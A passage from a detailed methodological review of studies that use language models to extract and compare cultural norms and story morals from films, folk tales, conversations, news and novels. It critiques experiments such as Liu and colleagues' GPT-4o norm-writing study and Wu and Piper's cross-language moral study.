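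Varimalla and colleagues also asked a smaller model whether characters had followed or broken a given norm. For the Chinese clips, it scored 42.5 out of 100 with the transcript alone and 61.5 with the video alone. For the American clips, it scored 69.4 with the transcript and 55.6 with the video. Chinese characters may convey more through gesture and expression, or the automatic transcripts may have been worse in Chinese. Either way, a study based on transcripts could lose more information about one culture than about another.

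Their annotators started from norms suggested by Gemini, because writing norms from scratch took too long in a pilot study and produced too many different ones. This limits the collection to norms that Gemini suggested. Annotators can correct a bad suggestion, but they will not usually add a missing norm, even the one a Chinese viewer would have noticed first.

### Word lists and questionnaires for folk tales

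Folk tales are an obvious corpus for this work, since many of them exist to teach a lesson. A 2023 study by Winston Wu and colleagues scored folk tales with a word list rather than a language model. The list sorts words by the moral concerns in moral foundations theory: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. The more "authority" words a tale contains, the higher it scores for authority.

Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) point out in *Probing Narrative Morals* that the words contributing most to the authority score included "father", "emperor" and "servant". Fathers and emperors are common in folk tales, and a tale in which a servant makes a fool of the emperor would still score highly. Mitran and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the main character in each of 2,697 tales from 55 countries and fill in a questionnaire about what that character did. The questions covered, for example, whether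 the character's actions showed respect for authority or involved betraying someone, so this method can distinguish an obedient servant from a rebellious one.

They found that the five concerns were common everywhere and that the regions differed less than one might expect. The tales showed only a modest tendency to portray characters positively, and not for every concern, whereas the earlier study had reported a general bias towards positive morals.

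Five students from North America answered the same questionnaire for 50 of the tales. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.65 for care and fairness, but at only 0.32 for authority and 0.36 for purity. The students also agreed least with one another on authority and purity. Mitran and colleagues suggest that these two depend more on culture. If so, the method would work worst on the norms that differ most between cultures.

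GPT-4o also rated moral content higher than the students did, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Mitran and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average excess for each concern, but they subtracted the same amount for every country. If GPT-4o overrates moral content more in Indian tales than in German ones, the correction leaves that difference in place, and North American students reading in English may not be able to detect it.

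### Comparing the same situation in two cultures

Researchers who compare themes across two sets of films may also mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference in norms. If Indian films contain more weddings, a model will extract more norms about marriage from them, even if Indians and Americans have the same expectations of a bride.

*Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by matching the situations first. The American norms came from Social Chemistry 101, the collection of rules of thumb about everyday situations, and the Chinese norms came from Zhihu, a website where people ask questions such as what to do about a friend who is cheating in an exam. The researchers translated the American situations, searched Zhihu for similar questions, and kept the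 3,069 closest matches by embedding similarity. About 80% of the matches in a sample of 100 were correct.

GPT-3 then turned the most popular answer to each question into rules of thumb, and classified the Chinese rule as agreeing with the American one, contradicting it, or unrelated to it. In one pair, about telling a teacher that a classmate cheated, the American rule was "It's wrong to be a tattle-tale", while the Chinese rule was that reporting the classmate is not wrong.

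Three people who had each lived with both cultures for at least ten years checked all the pairs. Only about 5% of the norms GPT-3 extracted were made up, but the checkers corrected its label for how two norms were related in 38% of cases. GPT-3 was much worse at comparing norms than at extracting them, so checking only the extraction would have missed most of the errors.

After the corrections, 35% of the pairs of rules agreed, 14% contradicted each other and 51% were unrelated. Among the related pairs, about 70% agreed. Contradictions were somewhat more likely in situations involving divorce or lost intimacy, but the correlations were no higher than 0.07.

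Contradictory popular answers don't necessarily mean that two cultures disagree. Plenty of Americans, for example, would report the cheat. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both rules may exist in both countries, with different levels of support, and that using only the top answer hides this. They also note that most Zhihu users have a university degree and that the site operates under Chinese censorship.

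### Letting a model check its own norms

Checking by hand is the slowest step, so some researchers have tried to automate it. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 extract norms from short stretches of English and Chinese conversation from sitcoms, a documentary, negotiations, phone calls and text messages. They then asked GPT-3 whether each norm was correct, and whether the conversation followed it, broke it or was irrelevant to it. They discarded norms that did badly on either question, which left more than 20,000.

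The second question is an improvement, because a model can easily produce a norm that is true but has nothing to do with the conversation. The first has a drawback, because GPT-3 was judging norms it had produced itself. On 100 norms that people had already judged, half of them correct, GPT-3 was right 81% of the time and a model one-sixteenth its size was right 82% of the time. Given one correct and one incorrect norm, the smaller model would score the correct one higher 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-3. Fung and colleagues think GPT-3 may have favoured norms because they sounded like its own writing. GPT-3 gave much better explanations than the smaller model, so there is some reason to use both.

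Unlike the studies of film and television, this one found little difference in quality between languages. Crowd workers gave the norms from Chinese and English conversations the same average correctness score, 4.6 out of 5. But they rated each norm on its own, and a bland norm about thanking people would get a high score in any language. The annotators in the film study had the stricter task of deciding whether the reason was the right one for that scene.

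Fung and colleagues also took pairs of contradictory norms from two cultures, hid the names of the cultures, and asked people who knew both to match each norm to its culture. Participants were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the norms are recognisable, but not that they are accurate, because a stereotype would also pass this test easily. One of the norms, that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day, came from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom.

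### News stories and a comparison group

*The Many Morals of AI* by Piper and Pearman (2026) is about news coverage, but its design would improve most of the studies above. They collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI from news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a one-sentence moral and a few keywords for each. The North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a moral about caution.

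The greater caution about AI in North American articles mostly reflected the more negative tone of North American news in general. Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles from the same organisations that were not about AI. About 41% of the North American articles in this group were negative, compared with 15% to 25% in the other regions. Once they took the tone of each article into account, the gap in caution fell to 5.0 points.

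Adjusting for tone may remove too much. An article that warns readers about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so the adjustment also removes some of the caution that Piper and Pearman wanted to measure. The comparison articles do not have this problem and are the more convincing part of the argument.

Nobody has done the same for the shame in Bollywood films. Rai and colleagues did not compare genres, so the larger number of shame passages might reflect a taste for family melodrama. Comparing Indian family dramas with American ones, and Indian thrillers with American ones, would give some idea of how much of the difference comes from genre.

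Piper and Pearman also used eight versions of their prompt and two models, to reduce the influence of any single wording. Annotators found most of the keywords from both models relevant, but the models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly. A study that uses one model may therefore produce a different list of values than it would have with another model reading the same articles.

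### Norms on the screen and norms in the population

All of these collections record norms as storytellers or other writers presented them and as a model then interpreted them, and either stage can distort the norms. Films exaggerate, and a corpus that covers thirty years gives an expectation from the early 1990s as much weight as a recent one. The model may add stereotypes that make cultures look more different than their stories are. It may also make cultures look more alike, since Wu and Piper found that the morals models draw from stories vary less across languages than the morals people draw, and concentrate on a narrower set of values.

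The Bollywood collection is still good evidence that screenwriters expect their audience to recognise shame over a daughter's marriage or pride in a son's success. But viewers can recognise a norm without holding it, and many may watch a film to see the heroine defy it.

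## An experiment in which people and GPT-4 wrote norms for the same film plots

In most studies of films and conversations, a model wrote the norms and people only checked them. Checking can catch a wrong norm, but it does not show what people would have written themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore had people and GPT-4 write one-sentence norms, called rules of thumb, for the same 80 film plots, and had other people rate them. They then had GPT-4 rate rules as someone from a given country would.

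The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, though the paper calls it GPT-4. The first author's master's thesis, *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o’s social norm biases* (Liu, 2025), uses the more exact name and repeats the main findings.

### How people and the model wrote the rules

The plots came from English Wikipedia, 20 each for films made in China, India, Iran and the United States. Liu and colleagues picked them at random from each country's medium-length plots. The Chinese, Indian and American plots averaged about 220 tokens (words or parts of words). The Iranian ones averaged 157, and the shortest had 56.

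The 88 people who wrote rules had each lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous fifteen years. About half were American, and only 10 were Chinese. Most were recruited through an online platform whose workers live in English-speaking countries, and all the Chinese, Indian and Iranian writers lived in North America or Britain.

Someone who knows two cultures might answer from either one, so Liu and colleagues used cultural priming, a technique from psychology in which people do a small task about a culture before the main task to bring that culture to mind. Iranian participants, for example, named or described pictures of a flag, a historical figure, a landmark, people at work and the new year festival of Nowruz, and wrote a few sentences about their own experience of the festival. Everyone did such a task, so the study cannot show whether the priming changed what they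 wrote.

Each person then read a plot and wrote three to five rules that it brought to mind and that people in their culture would accept. Each rule had to start from a verb in the plot, so the software highlighted the verbs. It also offered a menu of 625 judgment words. Three people worked on each film.

GPT-4o wrote five rules for each plot from a default prompt that named no country. It wrote another five with cultural prompting, in which it answered as someone from the film's country.

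### What the raters made of them

Another 56 people from the four countries did the priming task and then rated the rules, with about five people rating each one. They scored a rule's accuracy as a norm of their country from 1 to 5, and its culture-specificity from 1 (common to many cultures) to 5 (exclusive to theirs). They also said whether it reflected a stereotype. Liu and colleagues report these averages:

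| Measure | Writer | US | China | India | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–5) | GPT-4o, default | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| | GPT-4o, country named | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| | People | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Culture-specificity (1–5) | GPT-4o, default | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| | GPT-4o, country named | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| | People | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Share judged stereotypes | GPT-4o, default | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
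| | GPT-4o, country named | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | People | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as people's, except for China, where people's rules scored roughly 0.2 points higher. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because some rules would be accurate anywhere, such as "It is disgraceful to kill a child", which was shown to Iranian raters.

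The specificity scores address this problem, and GPT-4o's were lower than people's in all four countries. Liu and colleagues put the gap at 0.17 points (p = .037) and suggest that the model's accuracy comes partly from writing norms that nearly everyone accepts. The gap is small compared with the differences between countries. GPT-4o's norms for Iranian films scored 2.6 for specificity, while the norms Americans wrote for American films scored 1.9.

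Naming the country in the prompt made no significant difference to any of these results. Liu and colleagues point out that a plot contains names, places and customs, so GPT-4o could infer where a film was set even from the default prompt. Alternatively, the model may have been unable to write more specific norms. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the names and places from the plots and running both prompts again.

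### Two puzzles in the statistics

Liu and colleagues say that they collected 396 to 441 human-written rules for each culture, but their design allowed at most 300, since three people each wrote up to five rules for each of 20 films. The published regression implies 1,657 rules in all, or about 414 per culture. The reported range therefore almost certainly includes rules written by both people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote 200 rules for each culture, which leaves about 196 to 241 written by people.

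The paper also describes the American difference in accuracy as not significant, yet prints a coefficient of −0.31 and p = .003 beside it. A gap of 0.31 would also be much larger than the one in the averages. Most likely, the coefficient compares the American gap with the Chinese one. In China, people's rules scored 0.25 points higher than the model's. Adding −0.31 to that gives −0.06, which fits the tiny American difference. The American gap would then differ significantly from the Chinese gap, but not from zero.

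If this is right, the 0.17-point gap in specificity may also be for China alone and not an average over four countries. The other three gaps are at least as large, so the conclusion would probably still hold, but the test that gave p = .037 would not have tested it.

The regression also seems to treat the 1,657 rules as independent. Rules about the same film tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent rules would. The result is close to the usual threshold of .05 and could lose its significance if the analysis accounted for this similarity.

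### Why people's rules may have been more specific

People and GPT-4o got different instructions. The instructions for people began by asking for rules that fit the established norms and practices of their country. The model's prompt asked for rules that would explain good and bad behaviour to a computer, which it compared to a five-year-old who doesn't know how the world works. Both sets of instructions warned against overly generic statements, but someone explaining the basics to a small child would start with norms such as not cursing at people, which was one of the prompt's examples. Cultural prompting added a nationality but kept the comparison to a five-year-old.

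Priming may have widened the gap further. People who have just described their new year celebrations are probably more likely to think of a distinctively Iranian norm, and GPT-4o was not given that task. The experiment is decent evidence that the model wrote blander norms under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that it knew less. Giving the people and the model the same instructions would be easy and would help show whether it did.

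The specificity scores are also less reliable than their averages make them look. Five Chinese raters all gave "It is important to study hard" full marks for accuracy, but their specificity scores were 3, 1, 3, 1 and 5. The score depends on which other cultures a rater has in mind. Every rater lived in the United States or Canada, so many may have been comparing their home country with North America. Six Iranian raters gave "It is okay to marry your cousin" an average specificity of almost 4, although people in many other countries would accept it too.

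The non-American groups were small, with 14 raters for China, 10 for Iran and 7 for India. If five people rated each Indian rule, those seven must have rated about 300 each. One unusually strict person could shift all the Indian scores. The comparison between people and GPT-4o is safer, because the same group rated both.

The summaries may have made generic norms more likely, since any that Western editors wrote may lack the local details that a specific norm depends on. People from the country can fill in some of these details from experience. That would give them an advantage over the model, but it would come more from knowing the country than from reading the story well.

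Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The most similar later study, by Wu and Piper, compares people and models on the same stories but collects morals instead of norms.

### Whose ratings the default answers resemble

Liu and colleagues also tested which culture GPT-4o's judgments resemble when the prompt doesn't name one. They drew 20 rules at random from each country's set and asked the model to rate each rule's accuracy from 1 to 5. The default prompt mentioned no culture, while the other prompts asked how people with a Chinese, Indian, Iranian or American background would rate the rule. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times to get a distribution of ratings, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the default distribution was from each country's.

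Suppose that for one rule the default ratings are half 4s and half 5s, while the ratings given as a Chinese person are half 4s and half 2s. The average of the two distributions is then one quarter 2s, one half 4s and one quarter 5s. Each distribution contributes the same amount to the divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=2\times\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right)=0.5$$

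If the ratings given as an American are 80% 4s and 20% 5s, their divergence from the default is about 0.07, so for this rule the default is much closer to the American ratings.

Unlike the divergence, the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the scale into account, because it measures how far one set of ratings would have to move to match the other. If the Chinese ratings had included 3s instead of 2s, the distance would fall from 1.5 to 1, while the divergence would stay at 0.5. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for survey answers, along with their average.

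Liu and colleagues found these average divergences from the default ratings:

| Ratings given as someone from | Divergence from default |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.12 |
| Iran | 0.20 |
| India | 0.24 |
| China | 0.33 |

They conclude that GPT-4o is mostly aligned with the United States and least aligned with China. But GPT-4o produced the ratings on both sides of each comparison, so the test shows only that its default ratings are closer to its portrayal of Americans than to its portrayals of the other three groups. It does not show how closely the default ratings or the portrayals match real people.

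The distinction matters for one of the rules that gave the paper its title, "It is bad to work all of the time". GPT-4o's default ratings strongly supported the rule, but when it rated the rule as a Chinese person, its most likely answer was disagreement. Comparing the two would suggest a large distance between the default and China. Yet the actual Chinese raters moderately agreed with the rule, so the error was in GPT-4o's portrait of them. An exaggerated portrait like this would make the default look further from Chinese views than it is.

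Liu and colleagues cite *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) for the measure. The paper compares models' answers with people's answers to international surveys, using the square root of the divergence. Liu and colleagues could have made a similar, rough comparison because they already had people's ratings of the rules, although five ratings per rule make a very coarse distribution.

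Each country's figure also appears to be an average over that country's own 20 rules, so the countries would differ in their rules as well as their portraits. Raters found the American rules accurate and not very culture-specific. GPT-4o may rate such rules highly whatever background it is given, which could have lowered the American figure. This cannot explain the whole ranking, because the Iranian rules were the most culture-specific and Iran still came second. Rating all 80 rules from all four points of view would remove the problem.

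Small differences in the table mean little, because even two samples of 30 ratings from the same distribution would differ by about 0.02 on average if the ratings were spread over three options, and by more if spread over five.

### Default answers in newer models

Later studies mostly found that models lean towards the United States by default, with exceptions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models were from the populations of six countries. When no country was named, GPT-5 was 87 points from Americans, 187 from Indians and 237 from Chinese people. DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, was 52 points from Americans and 258 from Chinese people. A model from the French company Mistral was slightly closer to Japanese people than to Americans.

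The same figures show that a model's imitation of a population is a poor substitute for the population itself. When GPT-5 answered as an Iranian, its answers were 203 points from those of Iranians, no closer than its default answers, but only 84 points from those of Chinese people.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared the default answers of a system called JEV with the answers it gave as various Americans and Saudis. Its English default was closer to its average American answers than to its average Saudi ones, but far from both. On a line from the American average (0) to the Saudi average (1), the default was at 0.08. It was also 61.5 points away from the American average, when the two nationalities were only about 100 points apart. Almost all of that 61.5-point distance was in directions unrelated to the difference between Americans and Saudis.

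The default can also change with the task. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), metaphors from the default prompt were sometimes closer to American ones and sometimes to another culture's, depending on the subject. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) asked models to guess a user's country from a conversation with no clues. Many of the answers were "unknown", but the most common country was the United States. But when the models had to state a temperature or a distance, they mostly used metric units rather than the units Americans use. A model's default answers probably don't all reflect a single nationality.

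### Stereotypes in written rules and in ratings

Raters judged norms written by people to be stereotypes about 11 percentage points more often than those written by GPT-4o. A stereotype could be true in this study, so the lower rate is not necessarily a point in the model's favour. All five Indian raters gave "It is traditional to get an arranged marriage" full marks for accuracy and also called it a stereotype. Across all the norms, culture-specificity and stereotyping had a correlation of 0.46, so a writer who avoids anything that sounds like a stereotype will tend to write more generic norms.

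Liu and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. People may be more relaxed about stereotypes of their own group, GPT-4o may have learned too little about a culture to repeat stereotypes about it, or safety training may have made the model avoid them. They favour the last explanation and argue that the training hid the model's stereotypes without removing them.

To look for hidden stereotypes, the researchers gathered 338 rules. Most were the quarter of each culture's rules that raters had found most stereotyped, and the rest were a few whose opposite is a stereotype, including the one about overwork. GPT-4o then rated the rules from each country's point of view, as in the alignment test. The researchers reasoned that a model trained not to write offensive sentences might still reveal an association when it only has to give a number.

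The paper gives no overall result for the 338 rules. It presents four examples in which the ratings appear to reflect stereotypes:

- GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that living alone as a young bachelor is "not encouraged". The Iranian raters varied considerably.
- It predicted that Indians would strongly agree that it is commendable to marry within one's own religion, and the Indian raters did.
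- It predicted that Chinese people would mostly disagree with the rule about overwork.
- Its most likely rating from a Chinese person was neutral for "It is unethical to tell a lie to get benefits for yourself". Its ratings for the other countries showed stronger disapproval.

These examples show that GPT-4o can produce a stereotyped rating, but not how often it does. Its prediction in the Indian example is accurate, and Liu and colleagues include it because the raters also considered the norm a stereotype. Many of the 338 rules may be similar, since raters tended to find the published examples from China and India both accurate and stereotyped. A model that agreed with such rules would be right about what people think. An overall test would compare GPT-4o's rating of each rule with people's and check whether its errors are more often towards the stereotype than away from it.

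The overwork example is the most striking of the four, but it depends on only about four Chinese raters. The prompt is also ambiguous because it asked how accurately the rule reflects "social norms and practices" in China, which covers both what people approve of and what they do. Liu and colleagues take the low rating to mean that GPT-4o assumes most Chinese people are fine with constant work. It could also reflect the fact that many Chinese employers demand it. Younger workers have objected to the "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, because it is common. Asking separately whether people approve of overwork and whether they do it would show which interpretation is right.

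It is also unclear whether safety training explains the contrast between the written rules and the ratings, because the two tasks differ in other ways. A model writing about a plot can draw on the events in it, whereas a model predicting a nation's opinion has little to go on except generalisations about that nation. A better test would be to give the writing task to a version of the same model from before its safety training. If the training hides stereotypes, the earlier version should write more of them.

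The film experiment lacks an overall comparison of this kind, but a later study makes one for moral values instead of norms. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail et al., 2026) compares several GPT models' answers about the average person in 48 countries with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity. They also tended to overstate the moral concerns of some Western countries, such as the United States and Australia, and to understate those of non-Western ones, such as Nigeria and Indonesia. The example about lying fits that pattern, since GPT-4o predicted less disapproval from Chinese people than from anyone else, but the example about Iranian bachelors does not, since the model predicted more agreement with a strict norm than the raters expressed.

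## Experiments on the lessons people and models draw from stories

In the film-plot experiment, people had to start each norm from a verb in the plot. Readers have more freedom when they draw a moral from a story, because the same events can support several lessons. In "The Ant and the Grasshopper", for example, one reader may admire the ant's hard work while another objects to its refusal to share.

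Some tests count only one moral per story as correct. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) paired Chinese and English stories with a single moral each, and *Morables* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on fables in much the same way. These tests can show whether a model finds the usual lesson, but they count any other lesson as wrong, so they cannot show whether two cultures read a story differently.

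In *Story Morals*, Hobson and colleagues (2024) used a series of prompts to have GPT-4 write morals in its own words for folktales, novels, films, news and personal stories from social media. They checked the morals with automatic scores and human readers, and found them close to the ones people drew. The study left open whether a model's morals also differ between cultures as people's do, which Wu and Piper set out to test.

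### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper picked one novel from each of 14 countries, including *The Woman in the Dunes* from Japan and *Time for the Stars* from the United States. They took the plot summaries from Wikipedia and machine-translated each one into the other 13 languages, which gave 196 passages. Korean and Brazilian readers, for instance, read the same 14 stories.

Three people read each passage in their own language and wrote down the story's central lesson, which produced 588 human morals. Seven models also wrote one moral for each passage. They were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models. The researchers used cultural prompting, telling the model to imagine that it was a native speaker who had grown up in the country. They then scored the morals' embedding similarity with three different embedding models. Some of the averages were:

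| Writer of the moral | Similarity to a person who read the same passage | Similarity between the writer's morals for one story in different languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Phi-3 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

(For people, both columns compare morals by different individuals.)

GPT-4o and Gemini were slightly closer to individual readers than readers of the same language were to one another. Length accounts for part of this difference, since adjusting for the number of words in a regression reduces GPT-4o's lead over people from 0.042 to 0.019 and Gemini's from 0.044 to 0.035.

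All seven models drew morals that were more alike across languages than the morals people drew. According to the paper's text, two of the smaller models varied more than people did, but in its full results no model did.

The morals for a Dutch detective novel illustrate the scores. Thirteen of GPT-4o's 14 morals mention justice, as do seven of Gemini's, but only one in a sample of 14 human morals does. A Japanese reader concluded that even experienced detectives make mistakes, a French reader that some truths are better left untold, and a Hungarian reader that "selflessness means a lot".

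A model can also give similar morals because it has barely used the story. Eight of Phi-3's morals for the detective novel were versions of "kindness brings unexpected rewards."

### Why an average answer scores well

A model can be closer to people than they are to one another just by giving an answer near the middle, without understanding the story better than they do. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes a familiar example, Francis Galton's study of people guessing the weight of an ox. The middle half of the 787 guesses covered a range of 74 pounds, but the median guess was 9 pounds from the true weight. A guess in the middle is also closer to the other guesses, on average, than two random guesses are to each other. This holds even when there is no right answer, so it applies to stories, which have no true moral.

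The same thing happens with embeddings. Suppose $n$ people's morals are vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of length 1, and each pair has cosine similarity $\rho$. Let $\bar v$ be their average. Then

$$v_i\cdot\bar v=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n},\qquad \lVert\bar v\rVert^2=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

and so

$$\cos(v_i,\bar v)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the average's similarity with each person approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho=0.42$, this is about 0.65, compared with 0.42 between any two people.

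By this standard, 0.47 is not very impressive. The average of two readers' vectors in the same language would have a similarity of about 0.51 with a third reader's, which is higher than the result for GPT-4o or Gemini. The comparison is a little unfair because there may be no sentence whose meaning matches an average of vectors. Still, exceeding the typical similarity between two people is easy enough that a bland moral could do it.

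### Which morals readers preferred

Wu and Piper also asked people to choose between two morals, in a survey covering five of the stories in all 14 languages. The morals in each pair differed in whether they were written for that story or another one, and in whether the writer came from the reader's own culture. Some pairs included a moral by GPT-4o. People made 210 choices for each of ten types of comparison, or 2,100 in total.

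People strongly preferred morals written for the story they were shown, which suggests the morals were specific to their stories. They slightly preferred morals from their own culture, but with 210 choices, a preference has to reach about 57% to be distinguishable from chance, so a slight one is weak evidence. They consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own culture.

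Style probably explains part of the last result. For the Dutch detective novel, GPT-4o's morals averaged 16 words in English translation, compared with 8 for the sampled human ones. "Selflessness means a lot" looks careless beside a full sentence about justice and the innocent, whatever the reader thinks of its content. Wu and Piper did reduce one possible advantage by translating every moral into another language first, and then into the reader's.

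The preference may also be another effect of averaging. One person's moral may depend on a detail that other readers ignored, while a moral close to the average interpretation contains something that appeals to most of them. Readers who choose it show that they find it acceptable, which is useful to know for a chatbot that discusses books with the public, but their choice is little evidence of whether the model knows how Hungarians read the story.

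### Coding the morals by Schwartz's values

To see what the morals were about, Wu and Piper had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with any of Schwartz's ten values that it involved. (An appendix names OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GPT-4o.) The table gives the share of morals that received some of these labels:

| Value | Labelled by | People's morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
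|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 44.9% | 24.0% |
| | Gemini | 65.1% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| Benevolence | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| | Gemini | 29.3% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Achievement | GPT-4o | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| | Gemini | 14.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Power | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| | Gemini | 7.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The two labellers differed widely in how often they assigned a value. GPT-4o found security in about a sixth of people's morals, and Gemini found it in almost two-thirds. They agreed on 85.3% of individual labels, but most labels were "no", and labellers assigning values at random at the same rates would agree nearly 70% of the time. The rates suggest that in almost all the disagreements, Gemini assigned a value and GPT-4o did not, which fits Wu and Piper's explanation that Gemini has a lower threshold.

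Both labellers found the common values more often in the models' morals than in people's. Wu and Piper add that the models under-represent power, achievement and hedonism. This is true of power and hedonism, but the results for achievement are mixed. The counts are also small. GPT-4o assigned the power label to about 16 human morals, three of its own and two of Gemini's.

People's morals also received fewer labels overall. Adding up the shares for all ten values shows that GPT-4o assigned an average of 0.83 labels to each human moral and 1.48 to each moral by GPT-4o or Gemini. At least 17% of the human morals must therefore have received no label from GPT-4o. Gemini also assigned fewer labels to the human morals, but the gap was smaller, with averages of 2.41 and 2.86.

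Many of the morals people wrote describe how the world works rather than what is desirable. For example, a Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you" about the Korean novel, and a Czech reader remarked that even an old hand can make a mistake. GPT-4o's morals tend to name a virtue, such as justice, courage or selfless love, which a labeller can easily match to a list.

The instructions may account for much of this. The models' prompt asked for a moral that would "reflect values that are important and widely accepted in your culture", while the survey asked people for the central lesson of the story. A model that mentions accepted values more often than people do is following its prompt, and people given the same instruction might have written fewer remarks about fate. As in the film-plot experiment, the researchers would have to give both groups the same instructions to test this.

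### Individual and cultural variation

Wu and Piper interpret the models' similar answers as a sign that the models lack cultural specificity. This is a claim of homogenisation, which means that a model's answers for different cultures are more alike than the answers of people from those cultures. The scores do show this, but it is much less clear whether the models are missing cultural differences, because most of the variation between people in the experiment was not cultural.

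Sharing a language raised the similarity between two people's morals by only 0.011, about 2% of the gap between 0.42 and identical answers. The paper gives p = .054 in the text but p = .005 in an appendix table, so it is unclear whether the effect is statistically significant, but its size is about the same in both.

One model answered for every language, while 42 different people answered for each story. The morals the model gave could be more alike than people's simply because they don't include differences between individuals.

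An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that knows each culture perfectly and always gives the average answer of that culture's readers. The averages for two languages have a dot product of 0.42, and each has a length of $\sqrt{0.431}$, so their similarity is

$$\frac{0.42}{0.431}\approx 0.97$$

This model would reproduce every cultural difference in the human data, but in Wu and Piper's test it would look far more homogenised than GPT-4o, whose morals had a similarity of 0.68. A model can therefore score high on the test and still have perfect cultural knowledge.

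This does not show that GPT-4o has such knowledge. Its Czech and Polish morals may differ by chance, since it would probably have worded the Czech one differently on a second run. One moral per passage is too few to rule this out.

Researchers could separate cultural from individual variation by collecting several morals from the model for each passage and measuring their similarity both within and between languages. For people, the ratio of between-language to within-language similarity is 0.97. A model that scored 0.70 within languages and 0.68 between them would also have a ratio of 0.97, so it would have about as much cultural variation as people relative to what its answers share, but much less individual variation. A second model that scored 0.70 on both would have no cultural variation, yet the two models could look the same in the published results.

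Repeated runs of one prompt would measure chance variation, and the researchers would also want the model to answer as readers of different ages, classes and opinions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates some sources of variation in answers to survey questions. It ran each question with ten random seeds to measure chance variation and in 30 wordings to measure sensitivity to the prompt, and compared both with the differences between models.

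Experiments also need to vary language and country separately, because Wu and Piper always changed them together. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), switching the prompt to Arabic reduced the spread of models' answers for different Arabic-speaking countries by 16% or 34%, depending on how the question was framed. A difference between the Portuguese and Korean morals could therefore come mainly from the language of the passage rather than from what the model knows about Brazil. Writing the whole prompt in the target language made GPT-4o's morals more alike across languages and Gemini's less alike.

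There is good evidence from other tasks that models lack individual variation. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared people's ratings on a six-point scale with ratings that models gave as members of the same culture. It calculated how many of the six points each group effectively used, where 1 means that everyone gave the same rating and 6 means that all ratings were equally common. Americans used 4.94 and models answering as Americans used 2.79. The gaps for Mexico and Chile were about as wide. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites replications of human experiments in which the standard deviation within groups was 45% lower for GPT-4 than for people, and 52% lower for Claude.

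Naming a country does not solve this. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models answered as someone from a country, their answers varied much less than those of people who live there. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) similarly found, using European survey data, that adding the country's name improved the match between simulated and real answers mainly by supplying an assumption about the whole country.

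Given these studies, a lack of individual variation likely explains at least part of Wu and Piper's result. A model could easily lack cultural variation too, and these studies do not rule that out.

The small cultural difference between people may be an underestimate. Eight of the 14 countries are European, and none is in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. All the readers came from the same online survey platform, so they may be more alike than other people from their countries are. A summary of a few hundred words leaves out much of what readers might interpret differently. Embedding similarity can also miss the difference between opposite lessons about the same subject. A similar experiment with Indian, Nigerian and American readers might show a larger difference.

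### Translated stories and AI-written answers

Machine translation could have distorted the morals people drew from the stories. It might have removed a culturally specific phrase, making readings more alike, or introduced an error that misled everyone in a language group, since they all read the same translation. Such an error would look like a cultural difference.

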